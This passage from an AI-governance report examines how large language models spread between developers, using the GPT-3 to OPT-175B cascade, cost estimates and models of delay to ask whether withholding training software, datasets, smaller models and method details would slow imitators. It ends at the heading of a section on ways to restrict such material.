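# Slowing the spread of AI models by controlling datasets, training software, smaller models and method details

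## What diffusion is and what would be controlled

In AI governance, diffusion is the spread of AI models, and of what others need to build them, from one actor (a company, state, university or individual) to another. A model diffuses when a second actor obtains it or something that does roughly the same job. Diffusion therefore includes a company training its own equivalent of a rival's model, even if it never obtains any of the rival's files.

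Efforts to limit diffusion usually start with a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and modify it. A model is closed if only its developer holds the weights, even when the public can send it questions over the internet, and open-weight if anyone may download them. Keeping weights secret does not stop outsiders from training a similar model, and much of what helps them is public: datasets, training software, smaller models and published details of method. Ben Cottier argued in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) that the spread of this material had sped up the spread of closed models, and he proposed restricting it too. The work came out of a fellowship at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, and draws on case studies of nine language models, about 500 hours of research and exchanges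 with some 30 experts. Cottier had medium to high confidence in his account of what happened but only low to medium confidence in the lessons he drew for governance, and many of his estimates span an order of magnitude.

People who want slower diffusion worry first about misuse, since each new holder of a capable model might do harm with it. They also worry about racing, because a developer with rivals close behind has a reason to skimp on safety. Diffusion also lets the leading developer use what others publish to reach very powerful systems sooner, which leaves less time for safety work. Cottier counts this among diffusion's most important effects. Opponents answer that outsiders can't scrutinise what they can't obtain, that secrecy protects the few leading firms from competition, and that people defending against AI-enabled attacks need good models too. They can also cite *A Cartography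 of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), which credits the growth of open language models with fostering a vibrant ecosystem of research and innovation. Much of the disagreement is about whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model, and whether the extra people who get access mostly work on safety or on making models stronger. Cottier favours slowing diffusion overall, with exceptions for outside scrutiny and some safety research.

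### The routes

Models and the means of building them can spread in several ways:

- In open publication, the developer puts the thing where anyone can get it.
- In replication, another actor trains a model from scratch to match an existing one in design and performance.
- In incremental research, an actor makes a small change to a known method and ends up with a comparable or better model.
- In independent discovery, two actors reach the same result without either copying the other.
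- In a leak, someone with legitimate access releases the thing without the developer's permission.
- In theft, someone takes it, for instance by hacking the developer's servers.
- In distillation, an actor trains its own model on the outputs of another, and RAND's *Model Extraction* rates copying through outputs as relatively easy where the developer has set no access controls or query limits.

Independent discovery differs from the others on the list because nothing passes between the two actors. It belongs there because secrecy achieves little if a rival is about to find the same thing anyway. Cottier's study centres on the language model GPT-3. He guesses that without the relevant papers, another actor would have needed six months to discover either a model with GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it. He is 90% confident that the true figure is between one and 18 months.

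In his cases, incremental research was the main way to get the weights of a GPT-3-like model until May 2022, when open publication overtook it. He left out leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have played a part so far. That is weak evidence about theft, because a researcher working from public sources would not find a theft that stayed secret.

### What goes into a model

Developers need four inputs: compute, data, algorithmic insights and talent.

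Compute means the arithmetic that training requires, and also the chips that perform it. A common rule of thumb is that the number of operations equals six times the number of parameters (roughly, weights) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which works out to about 3 × 10²³ operations.

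The data for a language model is mostly text. The amount of text matters, as do its variety and its relevance to what the developer wants the model to do.

An algorithmic insight is an idea that changes what developers know to be possible or worth trying. The standard example is the scaling laws, which OpenAI researchers published in January 2020. The laws describe how a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth, predictable curve as the model, the data and the compute grow. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory, revised the laws and found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Under the revised laws, a model with about 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens should match GPT-3. By the rule of thumb, training it would take roughly 10²³ operations, a third of GPT-3's total, without any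 change to the chips. Cottier also puts the reduction at about threefold.

Talent means people who can make all this work, including, at large scale, engineers who can keep a training run going across many chips and diagnose failures. Money can partly substitute for talent. Cottier estimates that replicating GPT-3 in 2022 with about $2 million for compute (90% interval $0.5–5 million) took talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million ($3–30 million), a team could afford more failed attempts and less efficient training, and four people with two years of relevant experience between them would be enough.

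Much of the policy interest has gone to compute, which Cottier also considers the input most worth governing. Later work gives some reason to look at the other inputs too. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in the newer models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concluded that caps on compute alone would probably not affect innovation dramatically. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly concludes that hardware restrictions may slow progress but can't prevent every gain from better algorithms. Both works are about algorithmic insights, so they don't show that restricting datasets or software would succeed where restricting chips falls short.

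Training happens in stages. In pretraining, which accounted for most of GPT-3's cost, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large and general body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset to make the model better at a particular task or style of answering. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a human rater or an automatic check scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each stage needs its own data, software and know-how.

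At every stage, the developers also have to choose hyperparameters. Belcic and Stryker explain in *What are LLM parameters?* that a model learns its weights from the training data, while hyperparameters are external to the model and guide the learning. One hyperparameter is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. A rate that is too high can make training unstable, and one that is too low wastes compute. Finding good values takes trial runs, which cost money, so a published list of values is useful to an imitator.

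### The GPT-3 case

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release the weights. Outsiders could use the model only through an interface that OpenAI controlled.

DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months later. Hardly anyone outside the company could have known, because DeepMind did not publish the Gopher paper until December 2021. It kept Gopher's weights private too. So within the year the capability had spread to a second well-resourced laboratory but to almost nobody else.

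Access did not widen until May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3's publication, when Meta AI released OPT-175B, a deliberate replication. OPT-175B barely met Cottier's standard for matching GPT-3. Its accuracy was about 2% worse on average across the 14 benchmarks he could compare, and 2% was his cut-off, which he acknowledged was somewhat arbitrary. Meta shared the weights only with researchers whose applications it approved, so the model was not fully open-weight. Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of people got access this way. In November 2022, he was still 90% confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 was available for anyone to download immediately. He knew of only one other explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3, by the independent research collective EleutherAI, which had stopped at a model of 20 billion parameters.

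By then the price had dropped a long way. These are Cottier's estimates, with 90% intervals for the costs:

| | GPT-3 (OpenAI, May 2020) | OPT-175B (Meta AI, May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final training run | $12M ($5M–$33M) | $1.7M ($1.5M–$2.3M) |
| Compute cost including experiments and failed attempts | $49M ($15M–$130M) | $6M ($4M–$10M) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

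The central figures imply that the final run became about seven times cheaper, but the intervals allow for anything from a twofold to a twentyfold fall in cost.

Better hardware explains a large part of it, since the chips Meta used can be up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had used, and no restriction on datasets or software would have held back that improvement. Cottier also credits newly public insights and open-source software with making the job technically easier. But he names the cost of compute and the shortage of talent as the main reasons diffusion took as long as it did, and says that data and insights were not significant bottlenecks. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to slow diffusion by controlling artifacts, though such controls could still slightly increase the time and skill an imitator needs once it has the compute.

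GPT-3's level of capability has long been widely available. The two models in Barnett's catalogue are both open-weight and far stronger than GPT-3. The case now serves as a fairly well-documented example of how long a closed model stayed out of general reach, and why.

### Three targets of control

Someone who wants to slow diffusion without touching compute or talent can try to control weights, algorithmic insights or model-relevant artifacts.

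GPT-3's weights fit in a file of about 350 gigabytes, which one company holds. Anyone who obtains the file has the whole model and needs only the hardware to run it, which costs far less than training did. Control over weights is therefore close to all or nothing, and a developer can't take them back after release.

An insight may fit in a sentence, and a developer can reveal it just by showing that something works. Cottier thinks this happened with GPT-3. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power, but they had not fully appreciated how useful such a model would be or how predictably scale would improve results until GPT-3 demonstrated both. He doubts that the other published material around GPT-3 made much difference to them. This is consistent with his finding that insights were not a major bottleneck for later imitators, because by then anyone could read them.

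The remaining target for controls is everything else that shortens an imitator's work. A dataset saves imitators from collecting and cleaning text, and training software saves them months of engineering. None of this is a working model, so restricting it can delay imitators or raise their costs but will rarely stop them. Much of it also comes from parties other than the closed model's developer, and those parties may not want to keep anything closed.

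Cottier generally defines an "artifact" as any product of AI research and development, including trained models and algorithmic insights. In his proposal, however, he contrasts restricting "model-relevant artifacts" with merely withholding weights or insights, which only makes sense if the term excludes those two. From here on, "artifact" has this narrower meaning and refers to anything, other than insights and the closed model's own weights, that helps someone produce an equivalent model. This includes the weights of a small open-weight model when someone hopes to use them to build an equivalent of a large closed model.

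Insights are harder to separate from method details, which are the specifics needed to carry out a known idea. Suppose a laboratory publishes a paper that reports a new scaling law and lists in an appendix the learning rates it used for each model. The law is an insight because it could persuade a rival to attempt a training run ten times larger than any it had planned. The learning rates are method details, and so a model-relevant artifact. They help someone who has already decided to train such a model and would otherwise have to search for good values. Although the same paper contains both, a developer could publish the law and withhold the learning rates.

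Insights and method details still overlap a little. The general claim that error falls predictably with scale is clearly an insight, but the law's fitted constants tell a reader how many parameters and tokens to use for a given budget, which is closer to a recipe. Learning rates for a series of model sizes may also let a reader work out the trend and extend it to a size the laboratory never reported. It seems most sensible to count the law and its constants as an insight and the list of learning rates as method details, though a skilled reader can sometimes get from one to the other. If the laboratory publishes the law but cuts the appendix, it has probably withheld the less valuable part, since Cottier ranks algorithmic insights first among the things developers should worry about publishing, ahead of training data, models, software tools and training code.

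## How a diffusion cascade works

An imitator usually needs training data, software and settings that work, and it tends to get them from several parties that did not help make the original model. Cottier calls the result a diffusion cascade, in which the spread of artifacts relevant to producing a closed model makes the model itself spread faster.

A diffusion cascade begins when one actor has a model that no other actor has all the knowledge and resources to produce. A company might have the money but no staff who have kept a training run going across a thousand chips, while a university group might have the skills but not the money. Other actors then publish partial progress, such as a cleaned dataset, a training program or a paper on how they got a smaller model to train properly. Each release gives someone part of what they lacked. Eventually one actor has everything it needs and trains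 an equivalent model. If it publishes the weights or the code, others can follow more cheaply.

A cascade can happen without anyone intending it and without a leak from the original developer. The word "faster" makes the definition difficult to apply, because chips keep getting cheaper and an equivalent would probably appear eventually even if nobody published any artifacts. The size of a cascade is the time between when an equivalent appeared and when it would have appeared without the artifacts. Nobody can observe the second date, so any estimate of the gap is partly a guess.

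### From GPT-3 to OPT-175B

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, published in May 2020, described the model's design and gave its hyperparameter values. OpenAI withheld the weights and neither released nor explained its training software. Outsiders therefore knew roughly what to build, but most had no ready dataset, no software that could train a model of that size, and far too few chips.

The missing program was a serious gap because a model with 175 billion parameters does not fit in one chip's memory. Its developers have to split the model and the work across many chips, which constantly exchange results. Engineers call this parallelism, and doing it badly leaves expensive chips idle. In September 2019, the chipmaker NVIDIA had released code called Megatron-LM for an 8-billion-parameter model based heavily on GPT-2, OpenAI's smaller predecessor to GPT-3. In April 2021, eleven months after the GPT-3 paper,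 Narayanan and colleagues published a paper on combining several kinds of parallelism so that training scales to thousands of chips, with Megatron-LM as the accompanying software. Cottier thinks this work filled a gap OpenAI had left. NVIDIA had its own reason to publish, since the code helps people train models on its chips.

The EleutherAI collective assembled a large text dataset called The Pile, without any funding, and published it. It then trained GPT-NeoX-20B on The Pile, using Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, a training library from Microsoft. It based the hyperparameters on those in the GPT-3 paper because running its own search at that size would have cost too much. The cloud company CoreWeave provided the chips for free because it wanted to test its hardware and learn what large training runs require. EleutherAI had hoped to match GPT-3's size, but CoreWeave's budget and a general chip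 shortage limited the model to 20 billion parameters.

Meta AI also used Megatron-LM, and part of The Pile, to train OPT-175B. Cottier estimates that Meta needed only 78 days from the start of the project to a trained model, including 33 days of training. Meta finished training in January 2022, the same month as EleutherAI, so it can't have built on the finished GPT-NeoX-20B, but both groups drew on the same public software and data. Six months later, BigScience, a research collaboration started by the AI company Hugging Face, released BLOOM, a model roughly as good as GPT-3. BigScience trained it with Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, using about $3 million worth of computing from French state agencies, and let anyone download the weights.

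This history shows who used what, but not that they couldn't have managed without it. Cottier guesses that ready-made GPT-3 training code would have saved two weeks for Meta, which had plenty of engineers, and two months for EleutherAI, whose contributors mostly worked part-time.

### The four drivers

Cottier names four kinds of material that drive a cascade and rates each for how much it had sped up diffusion by 2022, with 5 as the most important:

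| Driver | Rating | How it helps an imitator | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source training software | 5 | It puts much of the know-how of large-scale training into a form that others can run | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed |
| Insights and method details that accumulate across papers | 4 | Each developer discloses something different, and readers can combine the pieces | The 2021 paper on parallelism |
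| Smaller open-weight models | 3 | They show exactly how to implement a design that a paper only describes | GPT-2, the smaller OPT models |
| Open datasets | 3 | They save the work of collecting text and storing it in a usable format | The Pile |

The accumulation of details is the least visible of these. No single developer has to reveal a full recipe. If five laboratories keep their models closed but each publishes a paper on a different part of the process, a careful reader may learn more than any of them meant to reveal. Cottier's category mixes insights with method details, so the 4 is not a rating of method details alone.

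Smaller models get only a 3 because the papers already contained most of what developers could learn from them. The designs of all nine language models in his case studies were already public, and someone who has a small model's weights usually still has to train the large model from scratch.

The evidence behind the ratings is thin. Cottier judged them from general reasoning and his case studies, which are few and all come from one kind of AI. He called the database behind the cases a work in progress and expected most of its cells to stay empty. He did not try to predict how the ratings would change. He also did not calculate them from the cases, so another researcher with the same material could easily have swapped a 4 and a 5.

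His other rankings aren't fully consistent with this one either. In the summary that Rethink Priorities published, he judges that releases of training code, datasets and trained models affected diffusion less than published implementation details did, but here he ranks software above details. This may be partly because a general tool such as Megatron-LM is more useful to outsiders than the code behind one model. When he advises developers on what to worry about publishing, he puts training data and models ahead of software tools, though that advice is about future harm and the ratings are about the past. It seems safest to conclude that all four helped, that software probably helped most, and that the order of the rest is uncertain.

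The scale also compares artifacts only with one another, so a 5 for software doesn't mean that software mattered more than money or attention. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up the development of GPT-3-like models, followed by free compute from sponsors and then open-source training tools.

### Delay along a single route

Whether withholding an artifact delays an imitator depends on what else the imitator is waiting for. Commey (2026) gives the arithmetic for this in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, which models whether withholding a model's weights delays attackers or defenders more. Commey holds the release of data and training code fixed, so applying the same rules to artifacts extends the paper's analysis.

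Take a single route, such as replication, with several prerequisites. If the imitator can work on all of them at once, it is ready when the slowest is done:

time to readiness = max(time for compute, time for code, time for data)

If the tasks have to happen one after another, their durations add up instead.

Suppose an actor needs ten months to get compute, three to write the code and one to collect the data. Working on all three at once, it can start training after ten months. If the owner of a training library withholds it, the code takes five months instead of three, but the actor still starts after ten because getting compute takes longest. An actor that already has compute would start after five months instead of three, so the same restriction delays it by two months.

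A restriction on code would delay the actor without compute only if it made the coding take more than ten months, and the delay would equal only the time beyond ten months. If the restriction lengthened the coding by nine months, to twelve, the actor would be delayed by two months.

In practice the actor may not know in advance which prerequisite will be slowest. Sponsors sometimes provide compute, as CoreWeave did for EleutherAI. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance (again an invented figure) that a sponsor immediately gives the actor all the compute it needs. Raising the coding time from three months to five then delays the actor by two months in a fifth of cases and not at all in the rest, or 0.4 months on average. So withholding an artifact that is rarely the bottleneck can still add a small delay on average.

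For GPT-3-like models, the main bottleneck was usually compute, with engineering skill a lesser constraint. Cottier estimates that compute made up 87% of combined spending on compute and salaries (90% interval 64–98%). He warns that salaries understate how hard it is to find the right people, so we can't tell from this figure how much less of a constraint skill was. Sid Black, the main contributor to GPT-NeoX-20B, thought there was a 40–50% chance that his team had the skill to replicate GPT-3 and lacked only the compute. Cottier suspected that this was overconfident, since the team never got to try, but still thought it more than 20% likely. If Black was right, better code would have led to an earlier release of the 20-billion-parameter model but not an earlier full replication of GPT-3.

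The bottleneck rule does understate artifacts in one respect. It treats the prerequisites as separate, whereas good software and published settings also reduce how much compute an imitator has to pay for. A simplified form of Cottier's budget model makes the connection clear:

compute budget = operations in the final run × price per operation × overhead ÷ utilisation

Overhead is the project's total compute, including experiments and failed attempts, divided by the compute of the final run. Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the training achieves. In Cottier's illustration, a leading laboratory has an overhead of 2 and a utilisation of 0.5, while a less experienced team with a bigger budget has 5 and 0.3. At equal prices, the laboratory would pay about a quarter as much for the same model. Much of that difference comes from experience, but efficient software also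 raises utilisation, and a published list of hyperparameters lowers overhead by saving trial runs. Withholding the software and hyperparameters can therefore worsen the bottleneck for an actor short of money. Cottier was 70% confident in his conclusions from this cost model, provided readers allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the budget.

### Delay when there are several routes

An actor that can't replicate a model may still be able to distil it, steal it, or wait for somebody else to release a comparable one. The important measure is therefore how long the actor takes to get an adequate substitute by any route.

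Commey assumes that each route has a constant rate. A rate of 0.5 a year means an average wait of two years, and the chance of success in the coming month is the same however long the actor has already been trying. If a route has rate λ, the probability that it has still produced nothing after t years is e^(−λt). For independent routes, the probability that none of them has produced anything is the product of these terms, which is e raised to the power −(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)t. That is the formula for one route with all the rates added together. So:

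expected time to a substitute = 1 ÷ (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

Suppose an actor could replicate a model at a rate of 0.5 a year or distil it at a rate of 1.0 a year. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured real ones. Together they come to 1.5 a year, so the expected wait is two-thirds of a year, or 8 months. Various restrictions would change it as follows:

| Situation | Replication (per year) | Distillation (per year) | Expected wait |
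|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.5 | 1.0 | 8 months |
| Replication at half the rate | 0.25 | 1.0 | 9.6 months |
| No replication | 0 | 1.0 | 12 months |
| Both at half the rate | 0.25 | 0.5 | 16 months |
| No distillation | 0.5 | 0 | 24 months |

Halving the rate of replication adds only 1.6 months to the wait when distillation is also available, although it would double the wait from two years to four if replication were the only route. Even making replication impossible adds only four months, whereas closing the faster route, distillation, adds sixteen. A developer that withholds its data and code but lets outsiders collect as many of the model's outputs as they like may therefore be trying to slow the wrong route.

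This objection can be partly answered, because someone who distils a model still has to train one, and so needs training software and compute. Withholding software might therefore slow both routes, which is why the table includes a row with both rates halved. The 16 months in that row is much better than 9.6. The formula can't determine how much a particular artifact serves each route, which is an empirical question.

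The same reasoning applies to how long an artifact stays missing. If OpenAI keeps its training software private, outsiders lack an equivalent only until the first party able and willing to publish one does so. NVIDIA was one such party. The more such parties there are, the less one developer's secrecy delays outsiders, because their rates add up too.

Several of Commey's assumptions fit a cascade poorly. The routes are assumed to be independent, which rules out shocks that hit several at once, such as a chip shortage that slows both replication and distillation. The assumption of a constant rate fits even worse, since artifacts accumulate during a cascade and the rate of replication rises with them. One can read the formula as describing the period between two releases, with the rate rising at each new release. The two rules also can't be combined exactly because, as Commey points out, waiting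 for the slowest of several tasks does not generally produce a constant rate. Finally, the model treats a substitute as either adequate or not, but GPT-NeoX-20B was well short of GPT-3 and still good enough for some people who wanted GPT-3. None of these problems undermines the qualitative point that restricting one route achieves little when another is much faster.

### Publicity, and knowing that it can be done

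The account so far assumes that the imitator has already decided to build the model. DeepMind and Google had the means but had not quite made that decision. Cottier writes in the summary for Rethink Priorities that they were "bottlenecked by the insight" that scaling would be worthwhile. Withholding datasets or code from them would therefore have achieved close to nothing.

The other tasks begin only after the decision to start, so delaying that decision delays the whole project by the same amount, whichever prerequisite later proves slowest. A demonstration that something works is therefore unusually powerful, because it can prompt the decision sooner. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3's appearance sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months.

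Cottier reached this estimate in two steps. First he asked how far ahead of expectations GPT-3 was, and combined three answers. Extrapolating the average growth in training compute, he found that a model of GPT-3's size would have been expected about 25 months after GPT-3 arrived. The largest models are often well above the average trend, and when he allowed for this, the gap fell to two months. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory, who had trained large language models, thought GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories forward by about a year. Cottier weighted the three answers 30%, 50% and 20%, which gives 11 months (90% interval 5 to 17).

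He then adjusted the result by intuition, lowering it to six months and widening the interval. He lowered it partly because interest in large language models had been growing at the top laboratories since about 2018, and widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what DeepMind and Google had been planning. His six-month figure for independent discovery is the same guess, so neither figure is evidence for the other.

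Some testimony supports this. Geoffrey Irving, the last-named author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after he joined in October 2019, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, called GPT-3 impressive engineering but not a surprise. She said that laboratories like Google clearly had the resources to build such a model earlier, though she was unsure whether it would have been a priority. By contrast, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, reports that most observers, including its author, were surprised that the gains from scale did not tail off.

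The order of events fits Cottier's account fairly well. The South Korean company Naver was the first to announce another GPT-3-like model, in May 2021, a year after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier thinks a year is more than enough time to build one, which suggests that most of these projects began after GPT-3 had demonstrated the approach. DeepMind, which was already paying attention to scale, had a better model within seven months. Google took about 18 months by his estimate, despite its resources.

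Publicity is harder to separate from the bare knowledge that GPT-3 existed. OpenAI had tried to keep the announcement quiet by writing a deliberately dull paper and skipping the blog post that normally went with a major result. This worked for six weeks. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak until 11 July 2020, then rose to 36%, and peaked in the week of 19–25 July. Toby Shevlane, a researcher who studied the model's release, collected about 63,000 tweets that mentioned GPT-3 between 12 and 22 July. The rate rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours. The most popular tweets he found came from early users who had access through OpenAI's interface and were showing the model writing working software.

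These figures show that demonstrations drew far more attention than the paper did, but not that the attention changed what any laboratory built. Cottier ranks publicity first among the accelerating factors but says he is very uncertain whether it strongly influenced particular leading developers. He could not separate its effect from that of the paper or of inside knowledge shared among researchers.

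Structured access protects a model's weights but can still encourage others to replicate the model. OpenAI's interface let people use GPT-3 without giving them a copy, but it also produced the most persuasive evidence that the model was worth replicating. A developer acting alone can avoid this only by keeping the model secret, as DeepMind did with Gopher for a year. Secrecy means giving up customers, and the most capable rivals may still find out, since people at two leading laboratories agreed with Cottier that word sometimes gets around before publication.

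## Training software

Cottier rated open-source training software above the other drivers of a diffusion cascade. He meant specialised tools such as Megatron-LM, which train models too big for one chip across hundreds or thousands of chips. He excluded PyTorch, the general library that most AI researchers build on, as too basic.

### What the software does

Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, put the time needed to train GPT-3 on a single NVIDIA V100 chip at about 288 years. Training software shortens this by dividing the work among many chips, usually in several ways at once:

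- In data parallelism, several copies of the model train on different parts of the text, and the software regularly combines their updates so that the copies stay identical.
- In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic of each layer. They have to exchange results constantly, so this works best within one server, where the links between chips are fast.
- In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds different layers of the model and passes its results on to the next chip, as on an assembly line.

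A pipeline leaves chips idle at the start and end of every batch of text, while the first results travel down the line and the last ones clear it. To reduce the waste, the software cuts each batch into smaller pieces and feeds them in one after another. If the pipeline has p stages and the batch has m pieces, then:

idle time ÷ useful time = (p − 1) ÷ m

With 8 stages and 8 pieces, the ratio is 7/8, so the chips are idle almost half of the total time. With 64 pieces, the ratio falls to 7/64, or about 11%. Narayanan and colleagues reduced the idle time further by giving each chip several separate groups of layers instead of one continuous block. Using two groups per chip halves the idle time but doubles the traffic along the pipeline. They combined all three kinds of parallelism to run training steps for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 chips at 52% of their theoretical peak speed.

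Chips also fail, and a run that uses thousands of them for weeks is almost certain to be interrupted. The software therefore saves the model's state at intervals so that engineers can restart from the last saved point. Megatron Core, the library that grew out of Megatron-LM, also lets them reload a saved state onto a different arrangement of chips, as Yan, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, a technical report from NVIDIA.

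### Why the code is worth more than the paper

A paper can describe each of these techniques in a page or two, but combining them well is harder. Narayanan and colleagues found that a poor combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve training speed, which doubles the cost of compute. They offered rules of thumb for choosing a combination, but no automatic way to find the best one.

The choices have become more complicated since many developers moved to mixture-of-experts models. Such a model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. This reduces computation, but the experts sit on different chips, so each token's data has to be sent to the right chips and back at every mixture-of-experts layer. Yan and colleagues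 write that this traffic typically takes 20–60% of training time before optimisation.

The tuning of DeepSeek-V3 for two kinds of NVIDIA chip illustrates the specialist knowledge that goes into training software. On the older H100, much of the traffic has to cross slow links between servers, so the engineers had each chip send data for one piece of text while computing on another. That takes extra memory, which they freed by storing many numbers in 8 bits. On the newer GB200, all 64 chips that share a set of the model's experts have fast links to one another, so the traffic matters much less. The bottleneck there was the ordinary processor that issues instructions, which was too slow for the faster chips, so the engineers had to fix that instead. Someone who downloads the code gets working solutions to both problems without having to discover the problems themselves.

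Some of this expertise does not transfer. A researcher who had trained large models told Cottier that every company's hardware is somewhat different and that it is important to design the training around it. Sid Black of EleutherAI found Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed frustrating and slow to extend, although he was glad to have them and called Megatron-LM "really fast". By contrast, a graduate student who had replicated GPT-2 told Toby Shevlane that a high school student could do the same with the Megatron code and enough money. Cottier thinks something similar became true of GPT-3 after the 2021 update, but replicating GPT-3 was a much larger job, and Black's experience seems the better guide.

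### Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed

Cottier's case studies show how widely NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, which people often use together, had spread by 2022:

| Model | Developer | Specialised software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed |
| BLOOM | BigScience | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | NVIDIA and Microsoft | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed |
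| OPT-175B | Meta AI | Megatron-LM |
| PaLM | Google | T5X, JAX |
| Gopher, Chinchilla | DeepMind | JAX, Haiku |

Both companies and volunteers relied on NVIDIA's code. Google and DeepMind did not need it because they had tools from their own corporate group.

OpenAI is missing from the table because it kept its software private, so others had to spend time developing their own. EleutherAI's contributors worked regularly on their training code for more than a year, and NVIDIA's engineers independently worked out how to train at that scale, then released the result for free.

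NVIDIA gains from releasing training software for free because the software helps sell its chips. Shevlane pointed out that the company published the code for its first Megatron model but withheld the trained weights, which might have spared some customers from training their own model. The 2026 report by Yan and colleagues reflects the same interest, since it shows customers both how to use the software and why to buy the newer chip. When training DeepSeek-V3, they measured 1,048 trillion operations per second per chip on the GB200, against 368 trillion on the H100.

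### How much time open code saves

Cottier estimated that OpenAI's training code would have saved EleutherAI two months and Meta two weeks, with wide 90% intervals of one to six months and one to six weeks. He based the EleutherAI estimate on the 14 months between the start of its code repository in December 2020 and the release of GPT-NeoX-20B. He reasoned that code for the model they wanted to copy would have saved EleutherAI's contributors more than a month, even though they would still have had to adapt it to their own chips. For Meta, he had a project log covering about 11 weeks.

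He attributes the difference to Meta's greater engineering talent. But the savings are similar as a share of the whole project, at about 18% for Meta and 14% for EleutherAI. On these figures, open code helps the weaker team more mainly because its project takes much longer, though the intervals are too wide to put much weight on this.

Both teams already had Megatron-LM, so Cottier was estimating only what OpenAI's code would have added to the tools that were already public. The estimates don't show how long each team would have taken with none of those tools, which matters for any proposal to restrict them all. Cottier found the help from Megatron-LM difficult to quantify, but losing it would presumably have delayed EleutherAI by much more than two months.

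He expects much smaller effects for the leading developers. He is 90% confident that when training code is published a year or more after its model, it brings forward later releases from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft or Anthropic by at most one month, because these companies have private code that does the same job. He makes an exception for code that is published promptly and contains large efficiency gains that are new even to them. He had seen no strong evidence of such a case by 2022, but DeepSeek may have provided one since.

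### DeepSeek's releases and their reuse

DeepSeek published five sets of infrastructure code in the last week of February 2025, about two months after DeepSeek-V3. Xinhua's *DeepSeek's Open Source Week showcases commitment to open, collaborative AI ecosystem* (2025) lists them as FlashMLA, DeepEP, DeepGEMM, a set of parallelism strategies and a file system called 3FS. DeepSeek's *open infra index* (2025) describes the code as tested in production and says the company shared it because "every line shared becomes collective momentum that accelerates the journey", which approvingly describes something close to a diffusion cascade.

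DeepEP handles communication between experts, which can take more than half of training time. NVIDIA quickly adopted it. NVIDIA's Megatron Core now offers DeepEP as one option for moving tokens, and Yan and colleagues used it in their best configuration for the H100. NVIDIA also wrote an alternative, HybridEP, on the same principle, and adopted a training schedule that resembles DeepSeek's DualPipe. In *Anatomy of a high-performance EP kernel*, the engineer Finn credits DeepEP with setting the modern form of this kind of code. Moore Threads, a Chinese chipmaker that competes with NVIDIA, published *MT DeepEP*, a version for its own hardware.

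An American company's toolkit now includes a Chinese model developer's code, and a Chinese chip maker has reworked that code to run on an alternative to the American company's chips. This is good evidence that rivals reuse each other's code, at least among those who make chips and tools. It is weaker evidence about the leading model developers, who rarely disclose what they run. For example, NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 models with Megatron Core, but that doesn't establish that it used DeepEP for them.

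DeepSeek also benefited from software that others had released openly. Its training framework relies on PyTorch, and its inference engine, the program that runs finished models, began as a copy of the open-source project vLLM. DeepSeek considered publishing the full engine but decided against it, explaining that its version had diverged too far from the original and depended too heavily on internal systems. These obstacles suggest that even a company willing to publish its code will find some of it impractical to share.

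Other Chinese companies have published infrastructure code or details. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* mentions Moonshot AI's release of Mooncake, its system for serving models to users, and Baidu's account of how it split a training run across more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips.

Reinforcement learning requires another layer of software to alternate between a program that generates answers and one that trains the model on them. The two programs often run on the same chips, so the software must clear one program's data from memory to make room for the other's. It also has to copy the updated weights to the generating program after every training step. Even with identical weights, the two programs may calculate slightly different probabilities, and in a mixture-of-experts model they may send the same token to different experts. These mismatches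 can make training unstable.

Several open frameworks now deal with this, including veRL, slime and NVIDIA's NeMo RL. All three can use Megatron Core, which NVIDIA maintains, for the training itself. Outsiders also improve Megatron Core. For example, a volunteer's patch lets it record which experts handled each token during generation and reuse those choices in training.

### Ways to restrict it

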